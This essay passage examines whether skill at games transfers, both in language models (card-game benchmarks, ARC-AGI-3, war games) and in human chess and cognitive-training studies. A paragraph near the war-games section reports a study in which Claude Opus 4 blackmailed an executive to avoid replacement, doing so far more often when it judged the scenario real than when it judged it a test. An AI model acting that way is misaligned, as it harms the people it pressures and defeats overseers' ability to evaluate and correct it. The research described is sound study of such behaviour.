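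The language models received the rules, the current position and a list of legal moves, and played 30 matches of each game. GPT-4o won 8.9 per cent of its matches and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.5 per cent, while three models trained to reason at length, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and o1, won between 31 and 36 per cent. Some of the gap may exist only because the reasoning models could think in writing before choosing a move, whereas the ordinary models answered with a single number for their move. Developers do much of their reasoning training on mathematics and code, so the gap might also suggest transfer from those subjects to games, the opposite direction from the earlier experiments. All these models are several generations old.

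### Does strength in one game predict strength in another?

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on card games that a program assembles from parts, such as betting rounds, auctions and chances to peek at a hidden card. Kuhn poker is one of the simplest of these games. In a more complex one, each player starts with three of eight cards and may look at an opposing card between betting rounds, at a 50 per cent risk of paying a chip. Each King takes three points off the final hand. The program rejects games that last too long or strongly favour one seat. From 2,000 games that passed, the team chose 50 that differed as much as possible.

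Twelve models played 40,412 matches. The models played every deal twice, swapping seats, so that neither benefited from better cards. The team then gave each model a strength α, chosen so that the difference between two models best predicts the result:

margin = α(model 1) − α(model 2) + chance

The margin is the number of chips one model gains minus the number its opponent gains. GPT-6 Astra came first with +0.72, followed by GPT-5.4 with +0.64 and two Gemini models with +0.63, but the differences among these four could easily be due to chance. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, came last with −2.56. Astra's expected margin against Llama is the difference between their scores, 3.28, so it would take about 1.6 chips from Llama per deal.

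Shadarevian and colleagues could compute an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average, for 27 of the games. Five leading models broke even against it, while the three weakest lost about 0.9 chips a deal. However, an equilibrium strategy doesn't exploit predictable play. The strongest models almost always made the same choice in the same position, whereas good poker players vary their bluffs. The team estimates that an opponent who exploited this predictability would gain only about 0.06 chips a deal from the top models.

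Strength on the 50 games predicted strength elsewhere. The table gives the correlations between the models' ranking on other games and their original ranking.

| Other games | Agreement with the original ranking |
|---|---|
| Ten fresh games from the same generator | 0.96 |
| Ten generated card games without betting | 0.83 |
| Three further card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation, each taken separately | 0.66 to 0.88 |
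| The same six games combined | 0.95 |

This is good evidence that the ranking is not specific to betting. But newer models tend to beat older ones on any test, so the team held constant each model's score on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between answers. The agreement with the six games was still 0.90, though with only ten models the interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00. The games seem to have something in common beyond what people reward in a chatbot.

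The gap between strong and weak models grew in games where the best action depends on later stages of the deal and shrank in games where it depends on who the opponent is, so the stronger models' advantage may not be skill at reading opponents. When models could read the opponent's complete strategy, they gained about 0.7 chips a deal over playing the same opponent without that information. On five solved games, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded almost perfectly to a strategy they had read. Without that information, they achieved 81 and 71 per cent of the possible improvement over the worst response. The models had little chance to learn about an opponent through play, because each match was a single deal and they remembered nothing from earlier ones.

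### Playing without the rules

Models in both of these tests begin with a rulebook, but in ARC-AGI-3, an interactive successor to the puzzles based on Chollet's definition of intelligence, they have to discover the rules. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and may have up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. A model is told that it is playing a game and should win, but not what counts as winning. The player must find out what the keys do, which shapes are obstacles or tools, and what ends the level. The first level is easy enough that random moves sometimes solve it, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

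The designers avoided words, numbers and symbols such as a picture of a key, which would favour players with more cultural knowledge. They tested each environment on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished every level on their first encounter. The claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the environments therefore means that at least two testers finished each one, and a typical person may not finish them all.

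The score rewards learning with few actions. For each completed level, it compares the actions of a fairly efficient human player, *h*, with those of the model, *a*:

level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)², with a cap slightly above 1

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In an environment with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a model that finishes only the first level, in as many actions as the human, scores 6.7 per cent.

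When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent on the 55 environments reserved for testing commercial models. A model would get about the same score by finishing only the first level, at human speed, in four environments and no levels in the other 51. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached about 30 per cent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed the improvement to stronger logical reasoning, and that Opus 5 translated some tasks into algebra and worked out equations for reflections.

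In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in ARC Prize's standard test and 99.9 per cent in a second version that let it keep more of its earlier thinking. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels in the second version, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra also invented a compact notation for each environment. In one game, its notes included the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists planned changes to coloured mechanisms in order.

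Other companies soon produced similar results. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46 per cent in October, followed in November by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100. Smaller models remained far behind, even when they did well on the older ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few solved examples and applies it to a new case. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3 and 2.82. These models' skill at inferring rules from examples did not carry over to finding rules by experiment.

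### What a model may remember

The difference between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent comes from the harness, the software around a model that gives it observations and memory and turns its output into actions. Current models reason privately before they reply. ARC Prize's standard harness discards this reasoning after each action and passes on only the visible reply, in which the model can leave notes for itself. The provider adapter, the harness that produced the higher score, keeps the reasoning and compresses long conversations into summaries, using features OpenAI designed for its own models.

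The dispute began before Astra, in July, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness made GPT-5.6 Sol work out the game again at every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records of human play that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent.

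ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of special harnesses. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on other games. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another game. Much of the skill had come from the people who wrote the harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's reply to OpenAI, in which he rejected harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if each company uses its own settings.

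Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort, in per cent, help to explain the gap:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the harness mattered more than the reasoning, because Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the standard harness. But in the standard harness, a little private reasoning was worse than none. A likely explanation is that a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model with low effort thinks in private and loses that reasoning. If so, scores in the standard harness partly depend on how well a model records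 its thinking in its visible replies.

The adapter gives the model a memory but no knowledge of the games. Human testers remember their thoughts between moves, so using the adapter seems fairer when comparing models with people. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same treatment. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* objects that rival developers cannot use OpenAI's adapter, but this matters less now that Google and Anthropic have scores above 97. Those scores may also depend on adapters, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* combines results from both harnesses. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 needed an adapter to score 100 per cent.

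Better memory cannot account for most of the progress. GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same two features in OpenAI's July test and scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. Five weeks later, Astra scored about 98 per cent on the private games. But the widely repeated comparison of 99.9 with Sol's 7.8 exaggerates the improvement, because Sol's figure comes from the standard harness.

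A more serious doubt is that Astra's developer may have trained it on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could generate millions of imitation puzzles, have a model solve them and train it on the solutions. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. It made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 deliberately different from the public ones to make such practice less useful, but a developer could still have trained a model on a very wide range of small grid games. In that case, Astra's score would show impressive transfer from those games to new ones, but would be weaker evidence about tasks that are not games. ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, and notes that the benchmark's environments are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world.

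### "Almost certain failure"

The best language models now finish nearly all the private ARC-AGI-3 games and play newly generated card games about as well as anyone can. In a 2026 paper quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues claimed that when a language model faces a game it has not seen, "the result is almost certain failure". This fairly described the first ARC-AGI-3 results, but it is now wrong as a general statement about language models.

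But Togelius and his colleagues mainly had commercial video games in mind. Their proposed test is to play any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or the iOS App Store, with no earlier training on them and only as much playing time as a person needs. These games often run in real time and last for dozens of hours, and some have no clear definition of success. ARC-AGI-3 waits for each move, and its designers intended each environment to take a person about 20 minutes. Its scores therefore do not refute the claim that general video game playing remains unsolved.

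Models show some signs of progress on commercial games. OpenAI points to a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. However, that data probably included a great deal about the original Slay the Spire, and the sequel does not require real-time reactions. One success is also much weaker evidence than success across a hundred games chosen by popularity.

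Whether AI learns new games more slowly than people depends on the kind of system. Popular Science cites a reinforcement-learning agent that may need four million keystrokes, or about 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game, whereas people usually grasp even new mechanics in under ten hours. Slow learning remains a reasonable criticism of agents that learn from scratch. But Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than the median person, not counting the enormous amount of training it had beforehand.

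### Thirty playthroughs of the same game

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested whether models improve at a hard game with practice, which is a different ability from learning a small game in twenty minutes. The game was Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. Models received the rulebook, a database of cards and a map. They played the opening part of the game 10 or 30 times and could take notes between attempts. Only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted, so the models had reason to experiment in the earlier ones.

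GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve, and they stayed far below an experienced human player, who achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. Much of the difference came from a mechanic called fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck is empty. The human lost about 0.6 cards a round and so could play about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and played fewer than 8 rounds a day, while random play lost 3.5 cards a round and lasted about 5 rounds.

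The models also experimented very little. Players build a deck before each playthrough, and Epoch AI estimates that the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Decks fall into 32 types, counting only the main choices, yet every model used its favourite type in at least half of its practice games, and one used a single type throughout. A person with 24 practice games would presumably try more types.

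To test whether the models had taken poor notes, Epoch AI gave them a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. With the guide, they achieved between 2 and 3.5 more objectives. Epoch AI at first called this gain modest, but later added that a guide with more specific steps had a larger effect. The models could follow good advice better than they could produce it. Similarly, in the generated card games, models made excellent use of an opponent's strategy once they could read it.

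Another explanation, suggested by ARC-AGI-3, is that the software running the models discarded what they had learned. Epoch AI used a simple harness for its main runs, but it saw no significant improvement in informal trials with Codex, the OpenAI product that keeps private reasoning and summarises long sessions. Poor memory is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The models also predate Astra, and GPT-5.5 also did very badly on ARC-AGI-3, scoring 0.4 per cent. A repeat with Astra or one of its rivals would show whether a model that can work out a small game can also learn a long one. It should include more human players, because the human score comes from one expert and Epoch AI guesses that beginners would achieve at most 8 objectives.

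### From toy games to photographs

If performance on games reflects a broader ability, it should also predict performance outside them. *Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 image-reading models on 1,000 problems from toy games and 400 based on real images and videos, with the two sets matched by the reasoning involved. For example, a model might have to work out which face of a cube is on top after a series of rolls in the game set, and what changed during a step of furniture assembly in the real-world set.

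Across the 25 models, scores on the games predicted scores on the real images well, with a correlation of 0.935. But the models ranged from tiny ones with two billion parameters to the best commercial systems, and a range that wide produces high correlations on almost any pair of tests. The relation is much weaker among the strongest models. With the four categories of problem weighted equally, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 72 per cent on the games and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 57, but on real images GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 59 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 61. Qwen3.8-27B scored only about 50 on the games but 58 on real images.

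The team also tested whether games helped directly by showing four models one solved game problem before each real one. Scores rose by 4.9 points on problems about constraints, fell by 4.9 on fine visual details, and fell by 1.3 overall. This is a weak test of transfer, because the example was random and showed only the final answer, with no reasoning to imitate. Still, it illustrates how scores on two tests can be highly correlated even if practice on one doesn't help with the other. Liu, Feng and colleagues similarly note that the correlation does not show that models solve both kinds of problem in the same way.

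### Nuclear crises and other war games

War games are closer to the conflicts that worry governments, and they require strategic reasoning in the full sense. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and more than 300 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

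The models bluffed, tried to judge whether their rival's threats were credible, and considered how their reputation would affect the next turn. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, although full strategic attacks were rare. No model chose to surrender or make a concession, even when it was losing, and at most they reduced the level of violence.

GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against the other models when the crisis had no fixed end, but when it faced a deadline it escalated sharply and won three quarters of its games. Its behaviour in the open-ended games would have been a very poor guide to its behaviour under a deadline, even though the model, the rivals and the available actions were the same. With so few games, the exact percentages are not reliable, but the change in behaviour is hard to dismiss.

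Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had already found stable differences between companies' models in a simpler conflict. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), models played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The researchers varied the chance that a match would end after each round. When that chance was 75 per cent, a match lasted only 1.3 rounds on average, so a player had little reason to protect a partnership. Across nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's models exploited such conditions, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this hurt their results. Despite this pattern of cooperation, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was not gentle in a simulated nuclear crisis when it faced a deadline.

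Some of what looks like strategy may come from associations in the training text. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), Benjamin Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 foreign-policy scenarios written by experts. The models often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. They were only giving advice, not playing against an opponent who could respond. But a model that reasoned only from each side's interests and options should not change its advice when only the country's name changes.

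Few studies compare models with people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but the models differed from the experts in how aggressive they were and how they responded to instructions. The models' decisions hardly changed when the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, though real people that different would presumably disagree about going to war.

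The models' written reasoning can be a poor guide to how well they play, even within a single game. Shadarevian and colleagues had another model grade 9,778 passages of reasoning from the generated card games. Planning ahead correlated with higher winnings in games that required it, but reasoning about the opponent did not do so in games where the opponent mattered most.

Whether a model would act the same way outside a simulation also depends on whether it believes the simulation is real. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a role at a fictional company, where it could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. It chose blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that this was a test. The runs may have differed in other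 ways, but this result suggests that a simulation could make a model look much safer than it is. A war game could instead make a model look more dangerous than it is, since a model that thinks it is playing has less reason to avoid launching missiles. Researchers could check this by presenting the same crisis as a game, a training exercise and a request for advice from officials, and comparing the models' choices.

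## Whether chess and other strategy training transfers in people

People believed that games improve general mental ability long before programs could play them, and some AI researchers now rely on that belief. Xie, Ma and colleagues, for example, cited psychological research on human players as a reason to expect training on arcade-like games to improve a model's reasoning. Psychologists have tested such claims for more than a century, mostly with discouraging results.

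### Shared elements

In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people estimate the areas of rectangles and told them the true area after each guess. Their guesses became more accurate with practice, but they improved less on other shapes of similar size, and some did not improve on those at all. Even judging neighbouring sizes seemed to involve partly separate skills. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and 3.1 for an area of 42, and such jumps were more common than expected by chance.

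Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only where the two share identical elements, which can be ideas or habits. For example, a person who knows what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can use it to judge the area of a triangle, and one who has noticed a tendency to guess too low can add a little to every guess. The theory therefore allows far transfer when two tasks that look different share a useful step, but predicts that it will be rare.

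They also pointed out that they had measured only how well people performed after training. Practice might have helped people learn the second task faster without improving their first attempts at it, and the experiments would have missed this.

### Real and random chess positions

A famous experiment in *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) showed how specific a skill can be. A chess master, a good amateur and a beginner each saw a position for five seconds, then tried to rebuild it from memory. With positions from the middle of real games, which had 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

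Chase and Simon proposed that the master remembers familiar groups of pieces, or chunks. If short-term memory holds about five items, it can hold more than 20 pieces when each item is a group of four or five. A random board contains few familiar groups, so the master has to remember it piece by piece, like everyone else. To identify the chunks, Chase and Simon timed the players as they put pieces down, counting pieces placed less than two seconds apart as one chunk and a longer pause as the start of another.

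This suggests that chess skill depends heavily on knowledge of patterns that occur only in chess. Earlier work by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot supports this. He found that masters considered no more moves than weaker players but picked better ones to consider. Such knowledge is no use in algebra. However, a five-second memory test can't show whether a master has also learned a more general habit, such as checking for objections before acting on a plan.

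With only three players, the experiment was also too small to detect a modest advantage on random boards. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest group recalled random positions better than the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, the strongest group would do better in at least 12 of the 13 less than 0.2% of the time. But the advantage is small. For every extra 400 Elo points, players recall about one more piece from a random position, compared with about five more from a real game. Gobet and Simon argue that this fits the chunk theory, because a player who knows more patterns will find more of them on a random board by chance.

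### Chess lessons and the choice of comparison group

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability. Stronger players also tend to score higher than weaker ones. But people who are already good at such tests may be more likely to take up chess and to do well at it. To find out whether chess causes the difference, researchers have to teach it to some children and not to others.

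Studies of this kind usually report an effect size:

effect size = (average of the trained group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes from many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Sala and Gobet's *Beyond the 64 Squares* combined 24 studies of chess teaching, with 5,221 participants in total. The overall effect size was 0.34, with 0.38 for mathematics and 0.25 for literacy. An effect of 0.38 would move an average pupil ahead of about 65 per cent of the comparison group, which is a lot for roughly one lesson a week.

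Almost all of these studies used a passive control group, whose members carried on as usual. Chess pupils may do better than such a group because a new activity excites them or because their teachers expect more of them. An active control group accounts for this by doing some other engaging activity. Only one chess study in the meta-analysis had an active control group, and its effect was 0.10. There is more evidence on music training and working-memory training (practice at holding and updating information in mind). Sala and Gobet found effects of 0.25 for music and 0.18 for working memory against passive groups, but only 0.03 and 0.05 against active groups. The effect of working-memory training on other memory tasks was about the same against passive groups (0.46) and active groups (0.44), so using an active control group does not erase every effect.

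*Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* describes two experiments in which Sala and Gobet added the missing comparison for chess. In the first, 233 Italian pupils took 25 hours of chess lessons, 25 hours of checkers lessons or only their ordinary lessons. Their average scores on a six-question mathematics test, adjusted for age and earlier results, were 1.64 for chess, 1.75 for checkers and 1.83 for ordinary lessons. The pupils who played neither game did just as well as the others, so the similar scores for chess and checkers don't suggest that both strategy games helped. However, the researchers did not assign classes at random, and a small gain would not show up on such a short and difficult test.

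The second experiment compared chess with Go among 52 pupils, and the games replaced some lessons in mathematics and science. The chess class finished slightly behind the class that kept its ordinary lessons, and the Go class finished last. Each group was a single class, so a difference between teachers could easily explain the result.

Newer studies often have similar problems. *Benefits of Playing at School*, for instance, reports that board games improved children's visuospatial memory and mathematics, but its control classes had no special activity, and the teachers knew which group they were in.

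### A hundred English schools

The largest test of chess teaching was a trial in England funded by the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity. During the 2013–14 school year, pupils aged nine and ten received up to 30 hours of lessons from experienced players. According to the foundation's *Chess in Primary Schools*, the trial included 100 schools and 4,009 pupils, and chess was expected to replace subjects such as music or physical education. Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues assigned the lessons at random to avoid the weaknesses of earlier research, as described in *Does Teaching Children How to Play Cognitively Demanding Games Improve Their Educational Attainment?* (2018).

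A year after the lessons ended, the researchers found no difference between 1,965 chess pupils and 1,900 others in national test results for mathematics, science or literacy.

Sala, Foley and Gobet (2017), in *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills*, raise two objections. The pupils were tested a year after the lessons ended, so the tests could not detect a benefit that had faded, and the mathematics test was easy enough that about half the pupils scored above 75 per cent. John Foley worked for Chess in Schools and Communities, the charity that delivered the lessons, but the objections should still be judged on their merits. The first objection is fair, although a benefit that disappears within a year would be a poor example of improved general thinking. The second is weaker. The average score was 70 per cent with a standard deviation of 20, so an effect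 of 0.38 standard deviations would have meant a gain of about 7.6 percentage points, which most pupils had room to make.

### Many kinds of training together

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) tested whether other activities might transfer even if chess does not. It is a second-order meta-analysis, which combines the results of other meta-analyses, and it covers 332 samples and nearly 22,000 people. The table below shows the average far-transfer effects, as Gobet and Sala report them. The last column includes only comparisons with active control groups and corrects for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print successes and leave out failures.

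| Training | All comparisons | Active groups only, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Working memory, children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Music, children | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Other video games, adults | 0.15 | 0.00 |

The first chess figure is lower than the earlier 0.34. It comes from a reanalysis that used the same method for every activity and included only nine chess samples. Only three of those samples remain in the last column, so the zero for chess is much less certain than the zero for working memory.

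The method also tests whether some activities work better than others. Even if all of them had the same true effect, their averages would differ because each study tests a limited number of people. In the uncorrected results, the variance between the averages was 0.0013, less than the 0.0024 or so that sampling error alone would produce. The differences therefore give no reason to prefer music to chess, or either to video games.

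After correction, the averages have a standard deviation of about 0.012, much smaller than the 0.055 or so expected from sampling error. The correction for missing studies may have pulled them together, so I would not put much weight on the exact zeros. There is better evidence that the effects shrink when researchers use active control groups, because this also happens in the simpler comparisons for music and working memory. Sala and colleagues call the lack of generalisation "an invariant of human cognition", which is too strong a claim for evidence that comes mostly from short training programmes. Simon and Chase estimated that chess mastery takes about 10,000 hours, and no study has randomly assigned children to that much training.

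### The case for action video games

The strongest evidence for transfer comes from fast shooting games. In 2003, the psychologists Shawn Green and Daphne Bavelier had people who rarely played such games practise one for ten hours, while a comparison group played Tetris. The action players improved more on several tests of visual attention, and Green and Bavelier concluded that video-game playing is "capable of radically altering visual attentional processing". Because the comparison group also practised a game, the excitement of trying something new is unlikely to explain the difference. A 2018 meta-analysis by Benoit Bediou and colleagues, who are relatively favourable to action games, estimated the average benefit of training at about a third of a standard deviation.

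Gobet and Sala reply that the benefit vanishes after correction, as the table shows. They also cite an experiment with four different action games, in which players improved only at the abilities their game required. Both sides could be partly right. A player who must watch several enemies at the edges of a screen is practising something very close to a test of peripheral attention. Improvement on that test after ten hours of play would be impressive, but Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected it, and it has little to do with strategy.

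Supporters of cognitive training object more broadly to averaging different programmes. *Toward a Science of Effective Cognitive Training* describes far transfer as "still hotly debated" and recommends studying how training might work. Gobet and Sala answer that they tested for differences between programmes and found none beyond chance. Even so, an average can hide the effect of a particular teaching method. In 2016 Roberto Trinchero and Giovanni Sala reported that chess lessons improved children's mathematical problem-solving only when instructors also taught general problem-solving methods. If that result holds up, the children benefited from learning those methods, and chess was one way to practise them.

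### From pupils to language models

In both the human studies and the AI experiments, transfer is stronger between similar tasks. Hidden-role games, for example, helped models much more with the games they practised than with new ones. Weak comparison groups also exaggerate the benefit in both kinds of research. About a tenth of the effect of music lessons remained when the comparison was with active control groups, and about a tenth of one model's gain in *GameSmith* remained after the team subtracted what the model gained from non-game problems.

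The second resemblance probably has different causes in people and in the model, however. The comparison activities in the human studies seem to have raised motivation or expectations without teaching much that the tests measured. The non-game problems in *GameSmith* gave the model practice at written reasoning, or at least drew out reasoning it could already do. An active control that improves a model by 15 points is therefore not evidence that the model's gain was a placebo effect.

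Game training may also help a language model use mathematics it has already learned from text, but chess lessons cannot do this for a nine-year-old who has never learned algebra.

Training also affects a model more widely than it affects a person. Updating all of a network's parameters after a poker game also changes the ones it uses for mathematics. Side effects on other skills are therefore likely, and they can be harmful. Llama, for example, got worse at laboratory tasks after practising household chores, whereas chess pupils rarely become worse at reading.

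The most important difference between people and language models may be that the models write out their reasoning, so a habit such as listing cases can carry over from a bet to an equation. A chess master, as Chase and Simon describe one, recognises a good move at a glance but could not apply that recognition to algebra. In Thorndike and Woodworth's terms, poker and algebra share more elements for a language model than for a person who plays by intuition. A Go network such as KataGo is more like the chess master, and its trouble with unfamiliar rings of stones is consistent with this.

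The failure of chess lessons to transfer is a good reason to distrust any AI result without an active control, but it is weak evidence of how much a language model could gain from games. Models are easier to test than schoolchildren because researchers can give identical copies different training and then measure how quickly each learns something new. Researchers could use this to test whether earlier training speeds up later learning, a possibility that Thorndike and Woodworth left open.

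## The argument that pursuing goals in complex environments produces general ability

The experiments so far used modest amounts of training, mostly in small games. Some researchers expect far more from agents that pursue goals for a long time in a world nearly as complicated as ours. Their argument has four premises:

1. A rich environment, especially one that contains rivals, demands many different abilities.
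2. Strong enough optimisation for reward will find those abilities.
3. It will find them in a general form, not as a collection of local rules.
4. An agent with general abilities can use them to pursue new goals.

If all four premises are true, an agent trained to succeed in one complex world should become good at many other things. But someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that all four are true at about 41 per cent (0.8⁴).

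### Squirrels, pebbles and rivals

Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind give the best-known defence of the argument in *Reward is enough* (2021). They ask what a squirrel needs to avoid hunger. It has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, plan where to bury them and remember the places. It also has to mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are. Nobody has to reward the squirrel separately for memory or bluffing, because both help it to eat.

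The choice of reward may hardly matter. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns one point for every round pebble it collects. At first it needs to recognise and pick up pebbles. To collect more, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually run a pebble company. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence covers many environments, but on this view one environment is enough if the agent keeps meeting new situations in it. A fruit-eating animal, for instance, may meet a new tree every day and sometimes have to cope with an injury or a drought.

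The squirrel is an awkward example, though, because its ancestors spent millions of years under pressure to find food in a very rich environment, and squirrels still can't do algebra. An environment favors only the abilities that help an animal with a particular body and brain. Herbert Roitblat objects more broadly in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the claim is so vague it is almost meaningless. If an agent fails to learn some ability, a defender can always reply that the environment did not require it or that the agent was too weak. To test the claim, researchers would have to say in advance which abilities a given environment should produce.

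Competition with rivals is a more specific reason to expect agents to keep gaining abilities. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) describe a one-player version of Go in which the player tries to surround as much of the board as possible with black stones. The best solution is to place stones along the edge, and the player has nothing left to learn after finding it. When a second player adds white stones, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

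In this account, each player's improvement creates a new problem for the other. Suppose one army learns to attack at night. Its opponent now needs guards and lamps, which it had no reason to develop before, and once it has them, the attacker must find another tactic. Leibo and colleagues call such a self-generated series of problems an autocurriculum. It would save researchers from designing every new environment by hand, as hide-and-seek did on a small scale.

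The problems that competing players set each other may not keep getting harder. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that players can cycle through the same strategies, as some self-play systems do. Even if the problems do get harder, they may stay within one subject, as they would for two people who spent a lifetime playing Go against each other.

### Did rivalry make people intelligent?

Evolution appears to show that competition can produce general intelligence. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed in 1976 that our ancestors' intelligence evolved mainly in response to other members of their group. In his account, someone who could predict and manipulate companions gained status, which favoured companions who were harder to manipulate, and so on. Robin Dunbar later found that primate species living in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex (the brain's outer layer) relative to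 the rest of the brain.

Later evidence favours diet over social life as the explanation for large primate brains. Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 species in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017). After allowing for body size and shared ancestry, they found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters and that group size did not predict brain size. Fruit is scattered and seasonal, so finding it may take more memory and planning than finding leaves. However, Lauren Powell and colleagues reported in the same year that such results depend on the data set. Group size is also a crude measure of social difficulty, since living in a large herd may require less social strategy than living in a small troop.

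In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (2018), Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner tried to estimate what led humans to evolve large brains by modelling how much energy a brain uses and how much it helps obtain. The model produced brains of human size when about 60 per cent of the challenges were ecological, such as finding food, 30 per cent required cooperation, and 10 per cent were conflicts between groups. Competition between individuals, which is central to Humphrey's account, contributed almost nothing. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but they don't suggest that a zero-sum game imitates human evolution especially well.

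The argument therefore seems to depend more on a demanding world than on an opponent. This fits the experiments in which single-player puzzles improved language models about as much as competitive games did. Adding rivals may still be an easy way for a developer to make a simple world demanding.

### Strong optimisation and cheap tricks

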